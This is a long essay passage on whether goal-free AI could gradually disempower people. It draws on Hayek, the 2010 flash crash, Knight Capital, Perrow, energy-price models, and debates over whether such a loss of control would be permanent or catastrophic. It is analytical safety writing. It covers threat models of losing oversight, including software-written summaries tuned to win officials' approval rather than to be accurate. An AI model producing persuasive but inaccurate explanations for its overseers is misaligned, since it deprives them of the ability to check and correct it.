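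A legislature could save more time by holding fewer hearings and letting software settle the details. Its laws might then keep up with the technology, but the workers and local officials who would have testified would have less say in them. The problem is milder in a welfare office, where software that pays a claim in a day instead of six weeks helps a newly laid-off clerk, even if the office now needs fewer clerks of its own.

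## Whether an economy too complex for people to understand is new

A legislature that lets software settle the details of its laws may pass laws that none of its members could explain. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same problem across the economy. They argue that AI's work would be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee", and that in the worst case people would live like cattle on an industrial farm, dependent on systems they neither understand nor influence. This matters a great deal for the agentless version because software without goals would not resist its owners, so one of the few ways owners could lose control is by no longer understanding their businesses well enough to redirect them.

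### Nobody has ever understood the whole

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind has all the knowledge an economy uses. That knowledge exists only in scattered fragments, many of them about a particular time and place, such as which steamer is about to leave half empty. Hayek was arguing against central planning, and thought prices let people use such knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and tens of thousands of people use less of it, although perhaps only a handful know why. He saw this as a strength of markets, because it lets people benefit from far more knowledge than anyone could master.

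Read (1958), in *I, Pencil*, made a similar point about the pencil, which cost a few cents. American factories made about 1.5 billion pencils a year, yet Read claimed that no one on earth knew how to make one. The cedar came from California and Oregon, the graphite from Ceylon, the clay from Mississippi and the pumice in the eraser from Italy. Even the president of the pencil company knew only a tiny part of what the work required. Weber had said something similar about ministers and their officials, and Winner later said it about large technical systems.

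If disempowerment meant living in an economy that nobody understands as a whole, it would have happened long ago. But Hayek still thought people needed to understand their own part of the economy. He wanted to leave decisions to "the man on the spot", who knew the local facts, and he thought markets worked because people's "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap". If software makes the decisions, there may be no person on the spot who knows those facts.

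### What the pencil makers know

"Nobody understands the economy" can mean that nobody understands the whole, although someone understands each part, or that some parts are understood by nobody at all. Hayek and Read described the first situation, and their pencil factory shows how much people can do even when none of them understands the whole.

People who each know only their own step in making a pencil can still fix faults and object to harmful practices. Suppose a school complains that its pencils keep breaking. The factory's chemist checks with the kiln operator, who confirms that the leads still bake at 1,850 degrees Fahrenheit, and then finds that the latest clay is coarser than usual. The factory can fix this by grinding the clay. Similarly, a chemist who knows that cadmium sulfide, the pigment in the eraser, is poisonous can refuse to use it, and a graphite miner who sees that a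 tunnel is unsafe can report it to an inspector.

Now suppose that software runs the factory. It varies the ingredients, temperature and suppliers together, thousands of times a year, and keeps any change that lowers costs without increasing complaints. After two years the pencils cost 10 per cent less to make. The software has added an ingredient to the lacquer, and some children who chew their pencils develop a rash that nobody at the factory can explain. Nobody refused to add the ingredient or reported it, because nobody considered it. The owners can return to the old recipe, but it may not work with the new suppliers' materials.

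They could also hire a chemist to analyse the lacquer, as they might analyse a rival's, and check the software's records for when the ingredient first appeared. Things like this often go unexplained because nobody has yet paid to investigate them.

Economies have also long relied on things that nobody understood. Brewers used yeast for thousands of years before scientists discovered that a living organism was fermenting their beer. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since 1846, and researchers still can't fully explain how they work. People could use both fairly safely because yeast and ether behave much the same from one year to the next, which gave them time to learn from experience. They have much less time to learn from experience with software that changes its methods every week.

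### Twenty minutes in May 2010

Financial markets have relied for years on software that acts faster than people can follow. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked an index of large American companies. Each minute, its program aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. With few other buyers around, high-speed traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes. That raised trading volume, which made the program try to sell more. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, the program would try to sell 1,800 a minute instead of 900.

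The table gives the main events in New York time. It draws on the regulators' joint report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*, and on records from the exchange operator CME Group.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:45:28 pm | Buy orders are below 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the exchange's software halts trading in the contract |
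| 2:45:33 pm | Trading resumes, and the contract's price soon begins to recover |
| 2:47:54 pm | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent |
| 3:08 pm | Most prices are close to where they began |

The halt lasted five seconds. People at the exchange had written the rule for it in advance, and it worked even though nobody yet knew why prices were falling. But the halt covered only the futures contract. In the share markets, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Nasdaq, one of the stock exchanges, announced that it would cancel trades that far from the market price.

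Explaining the crash took longer. Regulators published a preliminary report after twelve days and a full one on 1 October, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010). The SEC's chairman thanked the staff for "scouring the data, interviewing market participants" (ThinkAdvisor, 2010). In 2016 Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, admitted manipulating the same market that day, according to the US futures regulator's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (CFTC, 2016). His program had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel. They made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the market and disappeared about five minutes before the halt.

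Researchers still disagree about how much each cause contributed. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active high-speed traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the previous three days, so the danger didn't require their programs to start behaving strangely. Even if someone understands every program in a market, nobody may have studied how the programs affect one another. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 with ten programs to almost 500,000 with a thousand.

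### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million on trades it made in 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A few days earlier, a technician had missed one of its eight order-routing servers when copying new code to them. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a later change had disabled the function's check for whether a customer's order had been filled. After the market opened, 212 small orders set off more than 4 million trades.

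Knight's staff had received 97 automatic e-mails about the error before the market opened, but they didn't usually read such messages. Once trading began, they tried to fix the error by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to those servers too. The losses brought Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

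A person could have understood every part of this system, and investigators later traced the fault to a change made in 2005. But Knight's staff lacked time and any real check on the router, although the law already required one. A law that requires companies to understand their software can produce little more than paperwork. Six months after the flash crash, the SEC had ordered brokers to adopt controls against erroneous orders. Knight's compliance department concluded that the company met the new rule, largely by listing the controls it already had, and the chief executive signed a certificate.

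Newer AI would make such an investigation harder because developers train it instead of writing its rules, so investigators can't find the faulty rule by reading the code. They also couldn't ask it to inform on others, as Sarao did. A judge spared him further prison in 2020 because he had helped the government identify other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). But investigators can run a program many times with slightly different inputs to see what changes its decision, which they can't do with a human trader.

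### When there is no time to find out

Exchanges can use automatic halts because a few seconds without trading does little harm. Several took effect on 9 April 2025 after an announcement about tariffs, according to the broker Interactive Brokers. Halting a city's electricity or food deliveries would do far more damage.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained why some systems are so hard to stop safely. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, if those systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step quickly triggers the next, with little slack for delays or substitutes.

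Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before someone closed a backup valve, and about half the core melted. Knight's staff made a similar mistake when they removed the working code.

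Perrow saw no good way to organise such systems. People on the spot need freedom to investigate unexpected interactions, but tight coupling requires fast, uniform responses that leave no room for discretion. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding new interactions. In the flash crash, for instance, many trading firms stopped trading because of their own safety limits, leaving even fewer buyers.

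Other researchers objected that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are also complex and tightly coupled, yet have few serious accidents. They attributed this largely to constant training and to staff who are allowed to intervene. On a carrier's flight deck, for example, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. This explanation is not much help if an organisation has replaced those staff with AI.

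Ordinary markets usually have more slack than nuclear plants. Hayek noted that when one supplier fails to deliver, another steps in and goods keep flowing. A pencil maker with a month's supply of graphite can also wait out a dock strike. AI could remove some of this slack, since a firm that forecasts demand more accurately can hold smaller stocks. Governments could require firms to keep stocks or to keep price quotes open for a minimum time, which would give people time to investigate a fault before it spreads. This would cost firms money, and as with the wholesalers, few would do it voluntarily if their rivals did not.

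### Opacity made by people

People can also make an economy hard to understand without software. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that stress in one place was increasingly likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker then reports $10 billion in sales, although the money came from its own investment and not from outside customers.

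The Bank of England expected the biggest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that their total exposure, including debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, is just over $4 trillion.

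This kind of complexity is familiar. Someone negotiated and signed each of these contracts, and a regulator with the legal power could demand copies and add them up. After the 2008 financial crisis, American law required firms to report most derivatives contracts to central databases so that regulators could do much the same. Some companies may also prefer to keep their finances obscure, which would be a political obstacle to understanding them.

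The Bank also warned that reliance on the same technologies and providers was connecting financial firms more closely. This is closer to the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe. Credit officers at fifty different lenders will make different mistakes and can notice one another's, but if all fifty lenders use the same model, they may all make the same mistake, and none will look unusual.

### Checking an answer without having found it

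AI might also make complicated systems easier to understand, and mathematics offers an encouraging example. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about how long it takes to find out whether any combination of values makes a logical formula with many yes-or-no variables true. It says that in the worst case this time grows exponentially with the number of variables (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible combinations.

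On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and Anthropic also posted a refutation. OpenAI's came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By late November, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026) had outlined the argument on a general-interest blog, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) had discussed a simpler refutation. Within about a month, people could learn a result that no person had found.

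People could trust the result before they understood it, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Similarly, finding values that make one of the formulas true may take a very long search, but anyone can test proposed values by substituting them. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, pointed out that people still have to check what the formal statement says, since a computer can verify a valid proof of the wrong claim.

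Some economic decisions allow similar checks. Anyone can add up the length of a delivery route or confirm that a tax bill follows the published rates. Auditors can also check decisions that are far too numerous to read. Suppose software places 100,000 orders and 1 per cent of them go to factories with locked fire exits. An auditor who examines 300 orders at random will find at least one of the bad ones with a probability of

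1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

This is a good reply to the argument that AI will do too much for people to oversee. It works less well for rare disasters. If only one of the 100,000 orders is dangerous, the auditor has a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. The auditor must also know the trade well enough to recognise a bad order.

### Decisions with no agreed standard

Farrell and Shalizi pointed out that many important decisions can't be right or wrong in the way a proof can, because they trade off goals that have no common measure. Suppose software recommends closing a town's maternity ward and moving the staff to a larger hospital. It predicts that specialised care will save two lives a year, while 30,000 people will live forty minutes further from help. Researchers could test the prediction, but not whether saving two lives a year is worth the longer journeys and the town's loss.

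Hayek's argument helps explain the difference. He wrote that if a planner knew all the available means and everyone's preferences, the problem of finding the best plan would be "purely one of logic". AI could then produce a plan and another program could verify it, much as Lean verifies a proof. But Hayek thought only individuals know how important their own ends are. Better software might learn far more about those ends from what people buy, write and complain about than any planner could in 1945. It still couldn't settle how to weigh one person's ends against another's.

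Firms can judge their decisions partly by comparing this year's profit with last year's. But profit leaves out harm to people outside the firm, and it doesn't show what would have happened under a different decision. Governments can sometimes find that out by trying a policy in fifty randomly chosen towns and comparing them with fifty others. Doctors test drugs this way even when they don't know how the drugs work. But the method is slow, and it can't test a decision that a country makes only once. It also covers only what somebody thought to measure, and in Christiano's scenario people can no longer tell whether the measures are right.

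An official who has to decide about the maternity ward doesn't need to follow every calculation. Ministers have always relied on summaries from experts, and AI could write clearer ones and answer questions at any hour. But a clear summary may not describe what produced the recommendation. If a supplier tests many styles of explanation and keeps the ones that officials approve fastest, the explanations could become more convincing without becoming more accurate, even though the software has no wish to deceive. Officials could buy a second opinion from another supplier's software, but that would help less if both suppliers had trained their software on the same data.

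### What would be new

People have long lived with economies that nobody understood as a whole, machines that outpaced their operators, and useful things that nobody could explain. But they could usually question someone involved or see the results for themselves. Investigators could question traders about the flash crash, and doctors who could not explain how ether worked had watched thousands of patients wake up. It would be new for software to make decisions throughout the economy, and change how it makes them, while nobody knows enough about some of the work to judge the results.

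Whether people could keep up would depend partly on how often things went wrong. Regulators needed nearly five months to produce their full report on the flash crash. Investigators would have years to learn from each equally puzzling failure if one occurred every decade, but if one occurred every week, about 21 investigations would be open at any time, and the software may change before any of them ended. AI could speed up the investigations too, if someone can judge its findings.

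This danger would affect owners as well as workers, so it supports the agentless version where the concentration view is strongest. Owners can give software new instructions without knowing how it works, just as passengers can direct a taxi without understanding the engine. But they have to be able to tell whether they are getting what they asked for. Owners who can't tell have only formal control, even if no machine or rival has taken anything from them.

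Owners could avoid it fairly cheaply, at least in ordinary businesses. A wholesaler with sales of £50 million could keep two experienced buyers for perhaps £100,000 a year, or 0.2 per cent of sales. That is a much smaller handicap than having people approve every order. The buyers would lose their skill if they only watched, so they would need to place some orders themselves. Airlines have a similar problem with autopilots and require pilots to keep practising in simulators.

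## Whether the loss would be permanent and catastrophic

If the wholesalers' owners laid off their last two buyers to save £100,000 a year, and owners and officials elsewhere made similar savings, people could lose control of much of the economy. That would be a serious harm, but it would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense only if it also kept humanity from achieving most of what it could have, and if nobody could ever undo it.

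### A smaller share or a smaller ration

Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to look like prosperity, even as firms give less and less attention to what people want. In culture, they compare it to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever of making and sharing their traditional art but little influence on the countries around them. In politics, crime would fall, services would improve and people would go on voting, but elections would have less effect.

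Kulveit and colleagues suggest several routes to absolute disempowerment, in which people go hungry or cold. One is competition for land and energy. Producers could also abandon the supply chains that people depend on because other customers are more profitable, and a state that no longer needed its citizens could take away their political voice.

The supply-chain route is weaker than it looks. A bakery closes when its own customers have less money or when flour and electricity cost more, not because a richer market has opened next door. In the 1990s the maker of eflornithine, a drug for sleeping sickness, stopped producing it because patients in central Africa couldn't pay. Production resumed in 2001, after pressure from doctors and soon after another company had begun selling the compound in a cream for unwanted facial hair. People whose incomes held up would therefore keep their supply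 chains unless the inputs became too expensive, so the price of land and energy is the more important question.

Suppose total spending in an economy is £1,000 billion a year, of which households spend £700 billion, roughly the American proportion. Households and other buyers each spend a tenth of their money on energy, and the economy produces 1,000 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Other buyers then raise their total spending from £300 billion to £6,300 billion, while households still spend £700 billion. How much energy households can now buy depends on how much the supply grows.

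| Case | Energy supply (TWh) | Household share of spending | Price per kWh | Energy households buy (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 70% | 10p | 700 |
| Supply doubles | 2,000 | 10% | 35p | 200 |
| Supply grows sevenfold | 7,000 | 10% | 10p | 700 |
| Supply grows fourteenfold | 14,000 | 10% | 5p | 1,400 |

Relative disempowerment is equally severe in the last three rows, since households' share of spending falls from 70 to 10 per cent in each. But households go cold only in the row where supply doubles. To keep using 700 terawatt-hours in that case, they would have to pay about 48p per kilowatt-hour and spend nearly half their budget on energy. Wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model, but a week's wage could still be too low to pay for a week's heating.

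The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries several thousand times as much energy as people use, so a sevenfold increase in energy supply is physically possible. But if energy use grew by 10 per cent a year, it would multiply a thousandfold in about 72 years and equal roughly a tenth of that sunlight. Energy collectors would then have to cover much of the planet's surface, competing with homes and farms for space. New supply can delay a shortage for decades, but not for centuries if growth on Earth never slows.

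### Who would buy the output

Somebody has to spend the other £6,300 billion. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy in which almost all activity goes into AI operations, including calculations "directed toward human-irrelevant goals". If the machines have no goals, some person or organisation must be ordering those calculations. A data centre's electricity is a cost of producing something else, and that something needs a buyer. In national accounts for the world as a whole, the only final buyers are households, governments, and firms that buy equipment to produce more later.

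This is the hardest question for the agentless version. Sales and production wouldn't necessarily stop if most people bought little, because whatever the economy earns from its sales is income for someone, even if not for workers. The outcome would depend on who held that money and what they ordered with it.

The simplest explanation for a shortage would be that a few rich owners use too much. A private space programme, for example, could use any amount of energy. Its owners might leave other people short without intending to, much as Highland landlords who wanted higher rents made people homeless without particularly wishing to. But power would still be in human hands, though fewer of them, and the owners could prevent the shortage by giving up a little of what they have.

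Firms could also buy from one another indefinitely. A factory could make robots that build more factories, which make more robots. In 1937 the mathematician John von Neumann published a model of an economy that reinvests its entire surplus in production. Workers in the model get only necessities, and the economy grows as fast as possible. If machines replaced the workers, the necessities would be electricity and spare parts. An economy with no final customer is therefore coherent in theory.

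It is harder to see why people would keep such an economy going. Owners invest because they hope to spend the proceeds eventually. If capital grows by 20 per cent a year, each year of waiting gives them a fifth more to spend, so some might wait all their lives, though their heirs may be less patient. Investment can stay high for a long time, as in China, where it has taken about two-fifths of output for some twenty years. But shareholders can demand dividends and governments can tax profits, so endless reinvestment would require some pressure that keeps them from doing so.

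A legal entity with no human beneficiary has no heirs eager to spend its wealth. Medieval monasteries were somewhat similar. They outlived their members and rarely sold anything, so donated land seldom came back on the market. English lawyers called this mortmain, or "dead hand". An endowed company run by software could accumulate property in the same way. If its wealth grew two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, its share would rise from a thousandth to about a tenth in some 230 years. It could crowd people out without anyone choosing this. But legislatures would have a long time to react, and they have dealt with the problem before. Edward I restricted gifts of land to the Church in 1279, and in the 1530s Henry VIII seized the monasteries' estates, perhaps a quarter of England's cultivated land.

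Military rivalry is the most dangerous source of demand, because a government in an arms race cannot decide for itself how much is enough. Britain devoted about half of its national income to the war in 1943. That year, between two and three million people died in a famine in British-ruled Bengal. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal had somewhat more food that year than in 1941, when there was no famine. War spending had raised incomes in Calcutta, the price of rice nearly tripled in nine months, and rural labourers could no longer afford it. Other scholars think the harvest was worse than Sen allowed. If Sen was right, the famine resembled the case in the second row of the table and did not require anyone to intend it.

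Food was also scarce in Britain, but the government rationed it and nobody starved. Ministers needed the support of British voters and workers, whereas Bengal's labourers had almost no way to pressure the government in London, which was slow to ship grain. Sen later observed that famines do not occur in democracies with a free press. More expensive energy would therefore probably leave people destitute only if they had also lost their political influence, because people who could vote out a government for letting them freeze could get a ration of electricity.

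Rivalry between countries could also create the pressure to keep reinvesting that would otherwise be missing. A country with a bigger economy in ten years can build more weapons then, so a government that fears its neighbour has a reason to discourage dividends and favour data centres over homes. Its ministers might all want people to have heated homes and still judge that the country couldn't spare the energy. This is the most plausible way for an economy without AI goals to starve people against nearly everyone's wishes. It requires intense rivalry, scarce energy and citizens with no say in government, all at once.

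### Damage that accumulates

Gradual change can end in disaster through collapse as well as scarcity. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken the economy, politics and public trust until an event that society could once have survived makes it collapse. Suppose a country can at first absorb a shock of size 100, and AI-related harms reduce this capacity by 3 a year while repairs restore 1. The country could survive a power failure of size 40 at any time in the first thirty years, but not after that.

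Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040 and describes several problems, each of which makes the others harder to fix. Fake evidence has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared, because AI systems do their own maintenance.

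Most of Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't require AI with goals, since the malice and haste come from people. But in that scenario the economy fails, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that grows richer while people lose their place in it. A collapse that shut down the data centres would make people's work necessary again, so the survivors would be poor but would regain some leverage over whoever tried to govern them.

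The claim that such a collapse would be irreversible needs its own support. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in widely scattered places and in different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster need not prevent recovery everywhere. Kasirzadeh's account gives good reasons to expect that separate harms would worsen one another, but weaker reasons to expect that nobody could rebuild.

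### What would stop people from reversing it

Software without goals would not try to keep its position, so any obstacle to reversing the loss must come from people or circumstances. Reversing it might be expensive, few people might still have the skills, or those who profit from the arrangement might block any change. Societies have faced all of these obstacles before and have often overcome them.

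Permanence is a very strong claim. If people had only a 1 per cent chance each year of regaining control, the loss would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five centuries. For the loss to be permanent, recovery has to become less likely as time passes. If the chance started at 1 per cent a year and halved every decade, the loss would have about an 82 per cent chance of never ending.

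The chance of recovering control might well fall over time. A generation that had never run a power grid would find it harder to take one back than the generation that handed it over, although software without goals would teach them if its owners allowed it. Assadi gives a longer-term reason the loss could last in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. New technology has repeatedly upset old arrangements, as industry upset agricultural societies. If technology eventually stopped changing, the most competitive arrangement could stay in place indefinitely.

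Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition leads to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. His main precedent is the rise of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, and larger groups tended to win fights with smaller ones. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and no one could have organised a worldwide refusal to farm.

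According to Assadi, a world government, strong agreements between states, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent such a future. If none of these exists, and if competition then inevitably prevails, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements, given that) × P(no defensive advantage, given both).

Illustrative values of 80, 60 and 50 per cent give a result of 24 per cent. The formula depends on the assumption that competition prevails whenever all three are missing. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though this probably makes them less competitive, and no rival has punished them for it. He suspects that this freedom comes from rapid growth and may not last. An evolutionary future also needn't be bad, because his definition doesn't specify how good or bad it would be.

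Earlier arrangements that seemed permanent ended for reasons that may not all apply to AI. Russian law bound peasants to their landlords' estates for more than two centuries. The tsar freed them in 1861, after defeat in the Crimean War had persuaded many officials that a country of serfs couldn't keep up with its rivals. Rivalry between states helped to free the serfs because free workers and soldiers were more useful. If machines were more useful than people, the same rivalry would push states to rely on machines instead.

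Japan's rulers shut out nearly all Europeans in the 1630s, and the policy lasted until American warships arrived in the 1850s. If people lost influence everywhere, there would be no outsiders to reverse the loss. This makes Jedlička's doubt that disempowerment would be global more important, since a single powerful country that kept people in charge could reverse the loss in other countries, as the American ships ended Japan's isolation. The Soviet system ended largely from within. When hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the Soviet Union was gone by the end of the year. Governments with automated forces would not face that kind of refusal.

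The death of rulers would remain another common cause of change, because successors often want something else. Assadi suggests that AI could weaken this too, because software can preserve a ruler's instructions exactly and keep enforcing them. But software without goals would follow a successor's instructions as readily as the original ruler's, unless that ruler had made sure that nobody could change the software's instructions. Such an arrangement could make a loss permanent even if the software had no goals. It would also require rulers to give up their own power to change the instructions, which few have been willing to do.

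Rivalry between states is the strongest obstacle to reversal, because it can stop people from regaining control even when they know exactly what they want. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in control, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. How much this matters depends on what a weaker country can withstand. North Korea's economy is about a sixtieth the size of South Korea's, yet its government survives, partly because it has nuclear weapons. A democracy with a reliable deterrent could likewise keep its human officials even if its economy fell far behind. It would lose that protection if AI made its missiles easy to find and destroy.

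Rivals have also reversed course together. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today, mainly because Washington and Moscow agreed to cuts that each could verify. That precedent is encouraging but limited, because both kept enough warheads to destroy the other and so neither had to accept much danger. Inspectors can also count missiles more easily than they can tell how many of a government's decisions people still make. If a country could gain a lasting lead by secretly replacing its officials with software, its rivals would be slow to trust an agreement.

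### Comfortable and powerless

The households in the third row of the table are as warm as ever and could have no practical complaint. Their position could still be a catastrophe, depending on how the term is defined. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) writes that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". These include extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives with little or no value. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's view that even locking in the present state of the world would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential is much greater.

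By this standard, we should compare what people have with what they could have had. The households in the third row are no poorer than before, but they direct only a tenth of an economy that has grown sevenfold. If the rest goes into weapons that cancel out a rival's weapons, humanity has lost the cures, discoveries and leisure that it could have paid for. But Ord's standard requires that humanity permanently lose most of its potential, with very little left. A fall to 10 per cent might not be enough by itself, but a share that kept shrinking towards zero would be.

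People can benefit from something they don't control, as a child does from a trust fund. An economy that people couldn't steer might go on producing medicine and good housing for a long time. The danger is that nobody could correct it if it stopped. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes another reason, from Ord, for caring about human influence. People are the only beings that we know of who respond to moral reasons, and without them the "capacity to push towards what is best" would disappear. Ord would extend the word "humanity" to any new moral agents that people created. Software without goals would not be a moral agent, so on this view losing influence to it is worse than losing influence to AI that could tell right from wrong and cared about the difference.

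The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Dystopia* describes Ord's three kinds of unrecoverable dystopia, which differ in whether nobody, some people or most people want them. The kind that nobody wants fits the agentless version best. In an example the entry takes from Scott Alexander, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system, but nobody dares to be the first to stop. An arms race that takes most of the world's electricity would be a more plausible example. If a few owners preferred the arrangement, it would be a dystopia that some people enforce on the rest, as the concentration view predicts.

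Of these outcomes, contented powerlessness is the closest to what most people want, and the claim that it would be a catastrophe is the most disputable. The entry notes that under classical utilitarianism, even a world where everyone lived as well as today's richest people might count as a dystopia if it stayed that way forever, because so much more happiness was possible. Many people would find it strange to call that world a dystopia. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering would worry far more about the cold households in the second row than the warm ones in the third. Calling comfortable powerlessness a catastrophe therefore requires both a prediction and a moral view that people can reasonably reject even if they accept the prediction.

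### When a loss of power might be no bad thing

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, argued in a January 2025 comment on Kulveit and colleagues' paper that a gradual and peaceful decline in human power could even be good. Growth often reduces some group's relative power, as industrialization did to the aristocracy, and few people now regret that. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. Barnett thinks that people and AI systems could likewise both benefit from trade, and that the systems may have interests that count morally.

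In an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett also objected that "disempowerment" covers very different outcomes. People might receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income and still live very well, or they might suffer something much worse. He considered the comfortable outcome acceptable and roughly what he expected, and thought the worse one less likely. The table supports the distinction, since the same fall in households' share can leave them colder, no worse off, or with twice as much energy.

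The rest of the argument depends heavily on what AI is like. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects AI systems with values of their own to be conscious and to share many human moral concepts, and compares giving them some control over the future to giving it to human children. In the agentless version, AI has no values. When the aristocracy lost influence, merchants, workers and farmers gained it, and the change looks good in hindsight because they gained. If people lost influence to software that wanted nothing, the software wouldn't benefit. It also couldn't trade with people, so any bargain would be with its owner.

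A program without goals could conceivably still have experiences, and those would matter morally. Greaves treats intelligence and sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain, as what makes humans special, and holds that successors with both could replace us without catastrophe. She adds that even a takeover by AI that felt nothing need not be catastrophic if the AI created large numbers of other beings with good lives. Software without goals would create such beings only if someone had told it to.

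Barnett's argument that people with secure property and cheap energy could live well with a tiny share of the economy still holds, since software that wanted nothing would have no reason of its own to take either from them. But his impartial case for welcoming the change mostly fails, and impartial reasoning may even count against the change. If a data centre outbids a town for electricity in order to design weapons that a rival will soon match, the town loses and the machine does not benefit, so even an observer who gave no special weight to human beings would send the electricity to the town.
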